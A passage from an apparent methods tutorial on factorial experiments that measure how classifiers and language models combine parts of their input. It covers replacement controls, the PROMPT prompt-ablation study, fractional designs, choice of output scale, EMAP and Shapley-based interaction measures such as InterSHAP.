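| Neutral | "My review" | What happens when the segment is present but uninformative? | What is neutral to a person may not be neutral to the classifier |
| Random | The title of a randomly chosen review | How much does the decision depend on having this title and not just any title? | The result depends on the mix of donors |
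| Opposite | "A waste of money" | Which segment prevails in a conflict? | Conflict and editing damage arrive together |

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) described the bias that blanks introduce: some image networks seemed to classify a partly masked picture by the pattern of the mask. Other fillers have problems too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the average of all the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey image, unlike a typical photograph. The bias from blanks also tends to grow as more of the input is removed. Sridhar and colleagues correct for it by adjusting the classifier's output scores, and get better results when they fit a separate correction for each proportion of the input that they blank.

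The filler can even change which explanation method scores best. Researchers often grade these methods by removing the features each one ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, filling with zeros favours one group of methods and filling with random noise favours another. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the same dependence on the filler in medical images. In its tests, even a reference explanation built so that it could not credit any irrelevant region did not consistently score among the best.

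When a blank and a neutral replacement give similar results, the oddness of the blank is an unlikely explanation for either. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two options, such as two drugs that each had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most. In 314 cases the named attribute differed from the one that best explained the choice according to a statistical model of earlier choices. Freedman and Toni then either deleted an attribute or set it to "medium" for both options:

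| Attribute changed | Choices that flipped after deletion | Choices that flipped after setting both to "medium" |
|---|---|---|
| The one the statistical model picked | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| The one the language model named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

Both replacements support the same conclusion, that the statistical model was better at finding the attribute that mattered.

Random and opposite replacements are easy to confuse because a random donor often conflicts with the rest of the input. If an experimenter draws backgrounds evenly from nine classes, however, one in nine will match the object by chance, and the others will favour eight different classes. This works well for making the background uninformative on average. But to find out whether the classifier follows the background, the experimenter must know which class each background favours and count how often the classifier outputs that class.

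### Swapping in a donor of the same class

An opposite replacement both introduces contrary evidence and leaves the input edited. To separate these effects, the experimenter can use a same-class swap, which follows the same editing procedure but replaces the segment with one that points to the same decision, taken from a different example. For instance, a photograph of a dog on a lawn gets the background of another dog photograph. Any loss of accuracy must then come from something other than conflicting evidence.

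Xiao and colleagues' results show how much this control can matter. They tested two copies of the same network, ResNet-50, one trained on the whole of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes in the test. The table gives the percentage of objects each classified correctly:

| Training images | Original picture | Same-class background | Random-class background |
|---|---|---|---|
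| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| Nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 |

The same-class column separates the effect of changing the background from the effect of changing its class. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 points when the new background comes from the same class, and 6.0 more when it comes from a random class. The other network loses 6.4 points and then 14.3 more, so it is more than twice as sensitive to the background's class. You can't see this difference by comparing only the original pictures with the random-background ones, because the total losses are nearly equal, at 19.9 and 20.7 points.

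Editing damage explains only part of the same-class loss. A new lawn may suit a particular dog less well than its own lawn did, and the cut-out object may carry a thin edge of its old background. Both problems also affect the random-class pictures, so they largely cancel when an experimenter compares the two edited versions. The congruent cells of a factorial design should therefore contain donors too, and the untouched original should serve as an extra reference rather than as the congruent cell.

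The swap also works for sound. *Beyond Answer Changes* (2026) used 600 ten-second soundscapes, each with a sound event that the audio model had to identify. The researchers replaced that event with either another recording of the same kind of sound, which leaves the right answer unchanged, or a recording of a different kind. For all 33 kinds of sound, answers changed more often after a different-kind replacement. The smallest gap between the two rates for any kind of sound was 21.9 percentage points in one model but only 3.8 in another. In that last case, a same-kind replacement changed the answer nearly as often as a different-kind one.

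### Matching the cells and fixing the classifier

Donors should resemble the segments they replace in every respect except the cue. In text, the usual confounds are length, style and position. If the negative titles are all long and the positive ones all short, the main effect of the title could be an effect of length. The simplest remedy is to choose pairs of similar length and register. Where that is impossible, the experimenter can include long and short titles of both kinds, which makes length another factor in the design and allows its effect to be measured.

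Balancing usually works better for position, because something has to come first. Freedman and Toni showed every pair of options twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and listed the attributes in two orders. That gave four prompts for each problem, so a general preference for the first option could not be mistaken for a preference for safer drugs. They also replaced durability with an attribute that should not matter, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The language models named it as decisive in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Including an irrelevant segment like this is a simple way to estimate how often a design produces false effects.

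The classifier must be the same in every cell, including its version, instructions, settings and the threshold at which a score becomes a decision. In one study of speech models, changing only the text reader reversed the result. Training a new classifier for each cell instead measures how much information the segment contains. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy on background-only pictures, so backgrounds do contain information about the class. But a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet reached only 17.8% on such pictures.

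Keeping the classifier fixed is harder when a company runs it remotely and may update it without notice. Testing inputs from all the cells in random order, instead of finishing one cell before starting the next, spreads the effect of any update across the cells.

### The PROMPT study

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, applied many of these precautions to the instructions given to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the model charts of 61 letter Es, each facing up, right, down or left, and asked it to report the direction of each one. They focused on two components of the full prompt. A decoding rule explained how to work out the direction from the shape of the letter, and a prohibited-reasoning block told the model not to think freely in words before answering. They fixed the prompts, charts, hypotheses and criteria in advance, ran the trials in random order, each in a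 new conversation, and scored the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

Four of their prompts, which they call arms, form a two-by-two design:

| Arm | Decoding rule | Prohibited reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 98.6% correct |
| B | No | Yes | 50.1% correct |
| D | No | No | 47 to 90 points below arm E on three charts |
| E | Yes | No | Within 2.3 points of arm A on all six charts |

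Arm C, a minimal prompt outside the two-by-two, scored 74.8%.

At first the study had no arm E. Hu and colleagues removed the rule from the full prompt to make arm B, then removed the block as well to make arm D. The first step lowered accuracy by 48.5 points. The second lowered it on one chart and raised it on another. A developer who stopped there would know that the block affects a prompt without the rule, but not what the block does in the full prompt or whether the rule works without the block.

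Arm E, the rule by itself, did about as well as the full prompt and beat arm D by an average of 74 points on the three charts chosen for that comparison. The block and the rule interact, since the block changes the answers when the rule is missing but makes almost no difference when the rule is present. Hu and colleagues' description of the rule as the only measurable active component therefore fits only prompts that contain the rule.

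A non-significant difference may only mean that a test was too small, so they needed stronger evidence to conclude that the block adds nothing. They set an *equivalence margin* of 10 percentage points in advance, the largest difference they would treat as none. The largest observed difference between A and E was 2.3 points, well within the margin. But the margin was generous. Arm A got 1.4% of the letters wrong, so arm E could have made eight times as many errors and stayed within it. Accuracy was also so close to 100% that the block could hardly have improved it, so a harder set of charts would have tested the block better.

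The comparison of arms B and C cannot identify which part of the prompt lowers the score, because the two arms differ in several ways at once. Hu and colleagues conclude from it that an elaborate prompt without its rule is actively harmful, since B scored 24.7 points below the minimal prompt. The average for arm B is also misleading, because the model was nearly perfect on some charts and failed badly on others. Of its wrong answers, 63% were "right", the direction in which a normal E points.

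A second experiment used 16 breast X-ray images, each in four orientations. The rule raised accuracy from 59.4% to 73.4%, a gain of 14.1 points before rounding, which just missed the researchers' 15-point threshold. Removing the block made no difference in three orientations, but in the fourth it lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 37.5%. Averaged over all four, the loss is about 6 points, which would have been within the 10-point margin from the first experiment. An equivalence test therefore needs to check each kind of input separately. The 25-point loss may be due to chance, since it amounts to four images out of 16.

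### When there are too many cells

Two segments with two levels each need four cells. Each additional two-level segment doubles the number, so *k* segments need 2*ᵏ* cells, or 16 for four segments and 1,024 for ten. If some segments have more than two levels, the number of cells is the product of the number of levels in each segment. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into layers and generates every combination. Three layers with five alternatives each would give 125 prompts.

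A *fractional factorial design* tests only a chosen subset of the cells. This saves effort but makes certain effects impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* gives a real example with four factors and eight cells. The system under test is a coding agent that writes simulator input files, not a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same. The factors are four aids for the agent: document retrieval (R), a compulsory check before it can stop (S), a validator it can call at any time (X) and a memory sheet (M). The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the files match a reference.

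To choose the cells, code each aid as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and keep the combinations whose four codes multiply to +1. These are the cells with an even number of aids:

| R | S | X | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.910 |
| + | − | − | + | 0.885 |
| − | + | − | + | 0.919 |
| + | + | − | − | 0.857 |
| − | − | + | + | 0.921 |
| + | − | + | − | 0.893 |
| − | + | + | − | 0.917 |
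| + | + | + | + | 0.885 |

Each aid is on in four cells and off in four, and the other aids are balanced within each group of four. Scores average 0.880 with retrieval and 0.917 without it, so its main effect is −0.037. The same calculation gives +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for memory and −0.008 for the compulsory check.

By Yates's definition, the interaction between retrieval and the compulsory check is the average score when both are on or both are off, minus the average when only one is on. This is 0.8933 − 0.9035, or about −0.010. But X and M are both on or both off in exactly the same cells as R and S, so −0.010 is the sum of the two interactions, and we can't separate them using the table. The interaction of R with X is combined with that of S with M in the same way, and R with M is combined with S with X. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the same three pairings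 for a chemical experiment with acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer, because the pairings depend on the choice of cells, not the subject.

The main effects have aliases too. The figure for retrieval includes the three-way interaction of the other aids, which experimenters usually assume is small. If retrieval and the compulsory check helped only in combination, an experimenter using this half of the cells could detect the effect but could not attribute it to that pair. Any such effect is probably small here. Variation between repeated runs gives each of these figures a standard error of about 0.009, so only the effect of retrieval stands out clearly.

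When an aliased pair matters, the experimenter can run more cells. The engineering handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, illustrates *semifolding*, which adds half of the missing combinations to an eight-run design. If three-way interactions are negligible, four well-chosen extra cells separate all three pairs, for a total of 12 cells instead of 16.

Testing only a fraction of the combinations becomes more worthwhile as the number of factors grows. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five ingredients of small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Each pairwise effect is aliased only with a three-way interaction, not with a main effect or another pairwise effect. But the chosen half does not contain the model with all five ingredients off, so the researchers had to treat that model as a separate comparison. Before choosing a fraction, it is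 worth checking that it includes the combinations of most interest, such as the one that resembles ordinary inputs.

A fractional design needs fewer cells than a full design, but it does not give more precise estimates from the same number of inputs. According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), the two designs are equally precise if they have the same total number of units and every effect is the same for every unit. With 800 reviews, an experimenter can put 100 in each of the eight cells of a fractional design or 50 in each of the 16 cells of the full design, and the main effects will be about equally precise. The full design also allows each interaction to be estimated separately. Fractional designs make sense when each new cell requires a new recording or another training run, but they are seldom useful when a short program can splice the text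 for any cell.

### A checklist for a finished design

These questions apply equally to a design of one's own and to a published study:

- Do at least two rival explanations predict different outputs in some cell?
- Could someone guess the content of a removed segment from what remains, including the size or shape of the gap?
- Does the classifier recognise each level of each segment by itself, and are the competing segments about equally clear?
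- Does each level have several donors, and does the result hold when any one of them is left out?
- Do the congruent cells contain donors, with the same editing as the incongruent ones?
- Does the choice of blank, neutral, random or opposite replacement fit the conclusion?
- Are length, style and position matched or balanced across the cells?
- Did the same version of the classifier, with the same settings, process all the cells in mixed order?
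- How many outputs are missing from each cell? In the X-ray experiment, each prompt produced 64 answers. Hu and colleagues excluded five from the minimal prompt because they were unreadable, and none from the full one. That is a small difference, but a larger one could create an effect.
- If the design omits cells, which effects are aliases of each other, and does the conclusion depend on telling them apart?
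- Did the experimenters run the cells they had planned? *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) lists all its departures from a registered plan. The researchers ran 167 of 242 configurations, because of limits on access to the language model and a database that needed repeated resets, and they covered only three of the four planned levels of one factor.
- If the conclusion is that a segment makes no difference, did the experimenters set an equivalence margin beforehand, and was there room for the output to move in both directions?

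## Calculating separate and joint contributions

A few subtractions turn the outputs of a completed factorial design into main effects and interactions, but the results depend on the output scale.

### The formulas for two segments

Call the two levels of each segment 0 and 1, and let y₁₀ be the average output when segment A is at level 1 and segment B is at level 0. Then:

main effect of A = ½[(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)]

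main effect of B = ½[(y₀₁ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₁₀)]

interaction = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

The interaction is the effect of A when B is at level 1, minus the effect of A when B is at level 0. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the interaction is a property of the pair of segments. Yates halved this difference, so his −14.1 for the peas becomes −28.2 by this formula. The sign depends on which level is labelled 1, so it helps to give that label to the level that favours the decision.

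### One classifier on three scales

Suppose a review classifier gives log-odds of −4 for approval when the title and body are both negative, and making either one positive adds 3.

| Review | Log-odds of approval | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | −4 | 0.018 | reject (0) |
| Only the title positive | −1 | 0.269 | reject (0) |
| Only the body positive | −1 | 0.269 | reject (0) |
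| Both positive | 2 | 0.881 | approve (1) |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

In log-odds, the interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the classifier is additive. In probabilities, a positive title adds 0.25 when the body is negative and 0.61 when it is positive, so the interaction is 0.36. This interaction comes from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The curve is nearly flat at probabilities close to 0 and 1 and steep in the middle, and here the second positive segment moves the output through the steep part.

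The labels also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the wholly positive review passes, as under the "require both" rule. With a threshold of 0.25, three of the four reviews pass, as under "accept either", and the interaction becomes −1. Someone who saw only the labels might think these were two classifiers with opposite logic, although both add up the evidence in the same way.

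### Choosing and reporting a scale

The right scale depends on the question. A publisher who wants to know what will happen to mixed reviews needs labels or probabilities, because reviewers care about the decisions. A researcher who wants to know how the classifier combines evidence usually does better with log-odds, the scale on which Massaro's model of speech perception is additive. Many neural networks calculate this kind of score and convert it into a probability only at the last step.

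Loftus (1978) drew a similar distinction for psychology in *On interpretation of interactions*. He argued that response probabilities are interesting only insofar as they reflect an underlying theoretical quantity, and that researchers must specify how the two are related before drawing conclusions. Experimenters who study classifiers have an advantage because they can often read the underlying score directly.

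*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) studies networks that predict how long patients with a brain tumour will survive. The networks receive tissue images and measurements of gene activity, and output the logarithm of a patient's risk. Swift and colleagues kept the logarithm because converting it to plain risk creates interactions. For example, if the baseline risk is 1, the image doubles it and the genes triple it, the two together raise it to 6. The interaction in plain risk is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, but in logarithms it is zero because the two effects add.

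Log-odds work poorly when the experimenter has only labels and every label in a cell is the same. A classifier that approves 24 out of 24 reviews has infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add one half to the count of each label, which gives log-odds of 3.9. But a classifier that approves 240 out of 240 would then get 6.2, so the figure mostly reflects the number of trials. An interaction calculated from such a cell is weak evidence about the classifier.

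The order of conversion and averaging also matters. Log-odds of −4 and 0 average −2, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.26, which has log-odds of about −1.05. If the classifier supplies scores, the experimenter should convert each one to the chosen scale before averaging over donors.

Researchers should report the average for every cell, so that readers can recalculate the effects, and state whether the conclusion holds on other reasonable scales. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of wellbeing surveys, recommends routinely testing results against monotonic transformations, which stretch or compress a scale without changing the order of the values.

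Choosing the scale after seeing the results is risky because an experimenter who searches for a scale without interactions will often find one, regardless of how the classifier combines the parts of its input. In *On rescaling data to fit the model*, Birnbaum (1982) criticised a procedure that transformed data from factorial experiments to match a model's predictions as closely as possible, then tested the fit without accounting for the degrees of freedom the transformation had used.

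### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions survive every monotonic transformation. These transformations keep values in the same order, so a segment that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another will do so on every such scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use "removable" for interactions that a monotonic transformation can eliminate, and warn that these do not allow unambiguous conclusions about hidden processes. A transformation can also create a removable interaction where there was none, as *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* points out.

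A quick check for a two-by-two table is to compare half the interaction with each main effect, ignoring signs. If half the interaction is smaller than both main effects, each segment pushes the output in a consistent direction, and some rescaling will make the table additive. If it is larger than a segment's main effect, that segment's effect reverses, and no rescaling will remove the interaction.

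| Example | Half the interaction | Main effects | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review probabilities | 0.18 | 0.43 and 0.43 | Yes |
| Yates's peas | 14.1 | 33.7 and 23.9 | Yes |
| Matching capitals to countries | 1 | 0 and 0 | No |

The rule agrees with a more general result in *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia Marques, 2014), which argues that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable, even when it is a main effect. If a segment helps in one context and hurts in another, its average effect may be positive on one scale and negative on another. An experimenter can apply the check to every two-by-two block of a larger table, but even if every block passes, there may be no single scale on which the whole table is additive.

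Labels need extra care because a threshold can give different scores the same label. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) considered the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two yes-or-no inputs. An additive score can reproduce 14 of them, including "require both" and "accept either". The exceptions are approving only when the inputs match and approving only when they differ. So in a two-by-two table of labels alone, only these two patterns prove that the underlying score has an interaction.

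### Uncertainty when segments recur

A crossed design uses each segment many times, so its outputs are not independent observations. Suppose an experimenter pairs each of 20 titles with each of 20 bodies, half of each positive and half negative. The 400 outputs come from only 20 titles and 20 bodies. If one positive title contains a word with an unusually strong effect on the classifier, that word will affect all 20 outputs for that title.

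To see how much this matters, suppose the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1 between titles of the same kind, 1 between bodies of the same kind, and 1 between particular pairings. The standard errors are:

| Effect | If the 400 outputs were independent | Allowing for repeated segments |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the title | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Interaction | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The usual calculation makes the main effect look almost three times as precise as it is. Adding bodies would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only ten titles of each kind. The interaction is more precise than the usual calculation makes it look, because each title appears with both kinds of body and its peculiarities cancel out. They cancel completely only if changing the body has the same effect with every title. If the effect varies between titles, the interaction's true standard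 error is larger than 0.20.

For a main effect, the experimenter only needs to average each title's outputs over all the bodies and compare the ten positive titles with the ten negative ones. For an interaction, the experimenter can draw whole titles and whole bodies at random with replacement, rebuild the table from them, and recalculate the interaction. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result depends on the choice of titles and bodies.

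Results can also differ between networks trained the same way, so a conclusion about a training method requires training several networks from different random starting points. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) used 15 such runs to test whether a new training objective increased interactions between types of input. On its two smallest test sets, with 686 and 138 examples, the interaction estimates varied too much to compare methods reliably, and more runs could not make up for having too few examples.

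### Showing that an interaction is negligible

Swift and colleagues estimated that interactions accounted for 4.82% of the output in their simplest network and 4.45% in another. The difference of −0.37 percentage points was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval of −1.89 to +1.15 means the second network's share could plausibly have been two-fifths lower than the first's or a quarter higher.

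To support a claim of "no interaction", the experimenter sets an equivalence margin in advance, as Hu and colleagues did for their prompts, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the interaction. If the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margins, the interaction is negligible by that standard. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each margin. The margin needs units, because an interaction of zero in log-odds can be 0.36 in probabilities.

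Such tests need a lot of data. With equal numbers of independent inputs in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many inputs. For example, if each cell has 100 inputs and an approval rate near one half, the interaction has a standard error of 0.10, and its 90% interval extends about 0.16 each way. The test would then fail at a margin of 0.10 even if the observed interaction were exactly zero. With 400 inputs per cell, the interval extends about 0.08 each way, so the test could succeed if the observed interaction were very close to zero.

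An effect can also be real but negligible. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, studied language models in which a small controller adjusts how strongly each layer contributes to each token (a word or part of a word). They replaced these adjustments with one fixed setting per layer in seven separately trained models. All seven predicted less well, so the effect was not chance, but the average loss rose by only 0.0013. They had decided beforehand to call the effect small if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 0.002, which it was.

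### Interactions and mechanisms

Li and colleagues warn that factorial contrasts are "not an additive decomposition into independent mechanisms", and another of their experiments shows why. Two main effects and an interaction do not imply that the classifier contains three separate processes, one for each segment and one that combines them.

They took a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, called MUDDPythia, whose controller decides how to mix information from earlier layers. They recorded the controller's coefficients for each passage, then ran the model again with coefficients taken from a different passage, shuffled among the tokens, or both. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose above its normal value:

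| | Original token order | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from the same passage | 0 | 2.964 |
| Coefficients from another passage | 1.907 | 3.006 |

The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, 3.006 − 1.907 − 2.964, or about −1.865. Using another passage's coefficients has a harmful effect of 1.907 by itself but adds only 0.042 once the coefficients have been shuffled. Li and colleagues conclude that the two changes damage overlapping functions or otherwise combine non-additively. A single process that matches coefficients to tokens could explain the whole table, because coefficients in the wrong places are useless, so it hardly matters which passage they came from.

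This interaction is also removable by the quick check above, because half of it (0.93) is slightly less than the smaller main effect (0.97). The two kinds of damage would add up if the loss were measured in some other way, so we can't tell from the table alone how many mechanisms there are.

Medical statisticians have faced the same problem when studying causes of disease. *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction* (2010) argues that inferring a mechanism from an interaction requires further assumptions and tests other than the standard ones. One useful assumption is that a factor never has opposite effects in different circumstances. In the paper's example circuit, for instance, closing another switch never turns the current off. Unlike the agricultural experimenters, who could not intervene on the internal components of a pea plant, researchers studying a classifier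 can often look for the mechanism directly by intervening on its components.

### Removing the interactions from a classifier's outputs

The formulas so far apply to a few chosen levels, but Hessel and Lee extended the idea to a whole test set of texts and images. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a classifier's outputs with the closest outputs that contain no interaction between text and image. If accuracy then falls, the interactions were helping the classifier give correct answers.

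For a test set of N text-image pairs, EMAP works as follows:

1. Pair every text with every image and run the classifier on all N² combinations, recording its scores before it converts them into probabilities.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
4. Average all N² scores to get the overall mean.
5. For each original pair, calculate text average + image average − overall mean.
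6. Use these new scores to make decisions, and compare their accuracy with the original classifier's.

Step 5 must subtract the overall mean because the text average and the image average both include it. One equation in the paper mistakenly adds the mean, but the paper's algorithm and worked example correctly subtract it.

Suppose a classifier reads three social media posts and gives each a score for positive mood, where anything above zero counts as positive. The original pairs are on the diagonal, in bold:

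| Text | Storm photo | Beach photo | Dog photo | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather" | **−1** | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| "First day of the holidays" | 0 | **3** | 3 | 2 |
| "Lost my keys" | −2 | −3 | **−1** | −2 |
| Image average | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The EMAP score for the first post is 3 + (−1) − 1 = 1. The classifier had treated "Lovely weather" above a storm as sarcasm and scored it −1, but the additive version gives it a positive score because the text's high average outweighs the photo's low one. The other two posts keep their scores, 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and −2 + 2 − 1 = −1. If the first post was indeed sarcastic, accuracy falls from three out of three to two out of three.

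Subtracting the EMAP score from the original score gives the part that only the combination can explain, here −1 − 1 = −2. In a two-by-two table, this remainder for y₁₁ is a quarter of the interaction formula, so EMAP extends the same calculation to more levels.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come closer to the original ones, as measured by the total squared difference over all N² combinations, including pairs that would never occur naturally. A test set of 500 pairs requires 250,000 scores, so for larger sets they recommend repeating the procedure on random samples of about 500 pairs.

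### What EMAP found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on an artificial task that cannot be solved additively. Each example contained two lists of numbers, standing for a text and an image, and the right answer depended on whether the products of their corresponding entries summed to a positive number. They then applied EMAP to LXMERT, a neural network that answers questions about pictures, on two question sets, VQA2 and GQA. The creators of both sets had balanced them to make the questions hard to answer from the question or picture alone.

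| Task and classifier | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after EMAP (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, polynomial classifier | 99.6 | 49.4 | 50 |
| Artificial task, neural network | 99.0 | 53.8 | 50 |
| VQA2, LXMERT | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA, LXMERT | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

For VQA2 and GQA, "guessing" means always giving the most common answer. LXMERT did much better than that even without interactions. Its additive scores were about as accurate as earlier networks that received only the question, which had scored 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets. So some of its accuracy came from cues in one segment, even on balanced questions.

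The results were more surprising on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as judging the mood of tweets or predicting which Reddit post would be more popular. Removing the interactions made essentially no difference on six of them. On the seventh, which classifies how a tweet's text and image are related, removing them lowered the score by 2.4 points.

On one of the tweet tasks, a linear classifier, which cannot model interactions between text and image, scored 76.1%, and a more flexible one scored 80.9%. The flexible classifier still scored 80.7% after EMAP, so nearly all the improvement must have come from using the text or the image better on its own. Comparing only the two classifiers could easily have led a researcher to credit the improvement to interactions, because a classifier can be highly non-linear within each segment and still add the two together.

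Hessel and Lee did not conclude that such tasks are inherently additive. The classifiers may have had too few examples to learn interactions, or represented the individual segments too poorly to combine them. Their results come from particular networks from around 2020, and current models could well behave differently on the same tasks.

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) later included EMAP in *MULTIVIZ*, a toolkit for inspecting models that process several kinds of input. They noted that EMAP's averages may become impractical to compute with more than two segments. Three segments with 500 versions each would need 125 million combinations.

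### More than two segments

Methods for several segments usually start from the Shapley value, the average effect of adding a segment to combinations of the others. When there are two segments and level 0 means that a segment is missing, the Shapley value equals the main effect.

The *Shapley interaction index* does the same for pairs. For segments *i* and *j*, take any set S of the remaining segments and calculate the familiar contrast:

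f(S with *i* and *j*) − f(S with *i*) − f(S with *j*) + f(S)

Here f is the classifier's output when it receives only the listed segments. The index is a weighted average of this contrast over all sets S. With three segments, it is the mean of the contrasts with and without the third segment.

A single importance score per segment can hide all of this. Imagine four programs that check a claim against three documents, each of which is either present or missing:

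| Rule | Shapley value of each document | Interaction index of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each document adds one third to the score | ⅓ | 0 |
| Approve only with all three | ⅓ | +½ |
| Approve with any one | ⅓ | −½ |
| Approve with any two | ⅓ | 0 |

The importance scores are identical even though the rules are very different. The interaction index distinguishes the second and third rules from the first, but it doesn't distinguish the fourth from the first. Under the fourth rule, "any two", a pair of documents has a contrast of +1 when the third document is missing and −1 when it is present, so the average is zero. An experimenter has to look at the separate contrasts, or calculate the three-way interaction, to discover that this rule is not additive.

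Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, criticize popular saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image and its caption, for the same reason. They propose a different interaction index for models that measure how well an image and a caption match. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley interactions between image patches and individual words. It reports positive and negative interactions separately so that cooperation between some patches and words does not hide suppression between others.

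Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, turned the index into a percentage called InterSHAP. For two segments, InterSHAP is the size of the interaction divided by the combined sizes of the interaction, the effect of adding A alone and the effect of adding B alone. They average each effect over the test set before taking its absolute value, so opposite effects in different examples can cancel.

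The percentage depends on choices such as whether to calculate it from log-odds or probabilities. Wenderoth and colleagues use probabilities. If the review example had missing segments instead of negative ones, the classifier would score 0% with log-odds and 42% with probabilities.

The result also depends on what replaces a missing segment. For one of their networks, Swift and colleagues got 3.0% when they used the segment's average over the data, 3.5% when they used a segment from a random patient, and 12.1% when they used zeros. They attribute the 12.1% to inputs unlike any the network had seen. Their printed formula leaves part of the interaction in each segment's own contribution, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Wenderoth and colleagues.

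### Interactions that exist and interactions that help

InterSHAP measures how much the output depends on the combination of segments, whether or not the output is correct, while the drop in accuracy under EMAP measures how much that dependence improves accuracy. Wenderoth and colleagues calculated both for small neural networks trained on artificial data. The last column gives the loss in F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

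| What the training data contained | Output due to interactions (InterSHAP, %) | Loss under EMAP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All the information in one segment | 0.2 | 0 |
| Information only in the combination | 98.0 | 43.5 |
| The same information in both segments | 38.6 | 1.8 |
| Random labels | 57.8 | 0.6 |

The last row shows most clearly that an interaction can exist without being useful. There was nothing to learn from random labels, yet more than half of the network's behaviour came from combining the segments. A researcher using only EMAP would have concluded that this network was almost additive, and one using only InterSHAP might have thought it had learned something valuable about how the segments fit together.

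Interactions can also help in a few cases without affecting the overall score. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks to identify blood cell types from RNA and protein measurements, and removing interactions did not reduce accuracy. But the predictions for two rare cell types, which made up about 6% of the data, relied largely on interactions. This effect did not show up in the average, so calculating the loss separately for each class is worthwhile.

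An interaction may even make predictions worse. In a test of predicting patients' mortality from hospital records, one network scored 0.8 points higher after EMAP removed its interactions. Such a small gain could be due to chance, but a network can learn accidental combinations in its training data that mislead it on new examples.

The same table of N² scores can be used to measure both properties. In the three-post example, the squared deviations of the scores from their overall mean total 76, of which 16 remains after subtracting the additive scores. Interactions therefore account for 21% of the variation, and removing them changes one decision in three. In Hessel and Lee's worked example, removing interactions changes the three original scores from −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7 to −0.8, 2.1 and 0.5. Every score changes, which shows that interactions are present, but they affect no decision because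 no score crosses zero.

Several teams now report a higher interaction percentage as evidence that a training method works. *InfMasking* (2026) raised it from 0.25% to 8.91% on one dataset and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another, averaged over eight runs. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* reports smaller increases, from 5.78% to 7.32% and from 1.34% to 2.54%. These increases support the claim that the new methods make networks combine their inputs more, but the random-label result shows that a high percentage does not guarantee better answers.

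Swift and colleagues found no sign that more interaction meant better predictions. Their simplest network ranked pairs of patients by survival correctly 64% of the time, with 4.8% of its output due to interactions. Three other designs reached 81% to 82%, with 3.0% to 4.5% of their output due to interactions. One of these was built to produce interactions by multiplying image features by gene features, but they made up only 3.7% of its output. Four designs are weak evidence of a general trend, but they show that predictions can improve a great deal without more interaction.

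A more direct test of usefulness is to look at the inputs on which single segments fail. *MSCR* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, reports the interaction percentage and how often the full model is right when the audio-only predictor, the video-only predictor or both are wrong. The full model's correct answers are most likely to depend on the combination when both predictors are wrong. However, an additive model can also get some of these inputs right, because two cues that each fall short of the threshold may pass it together.

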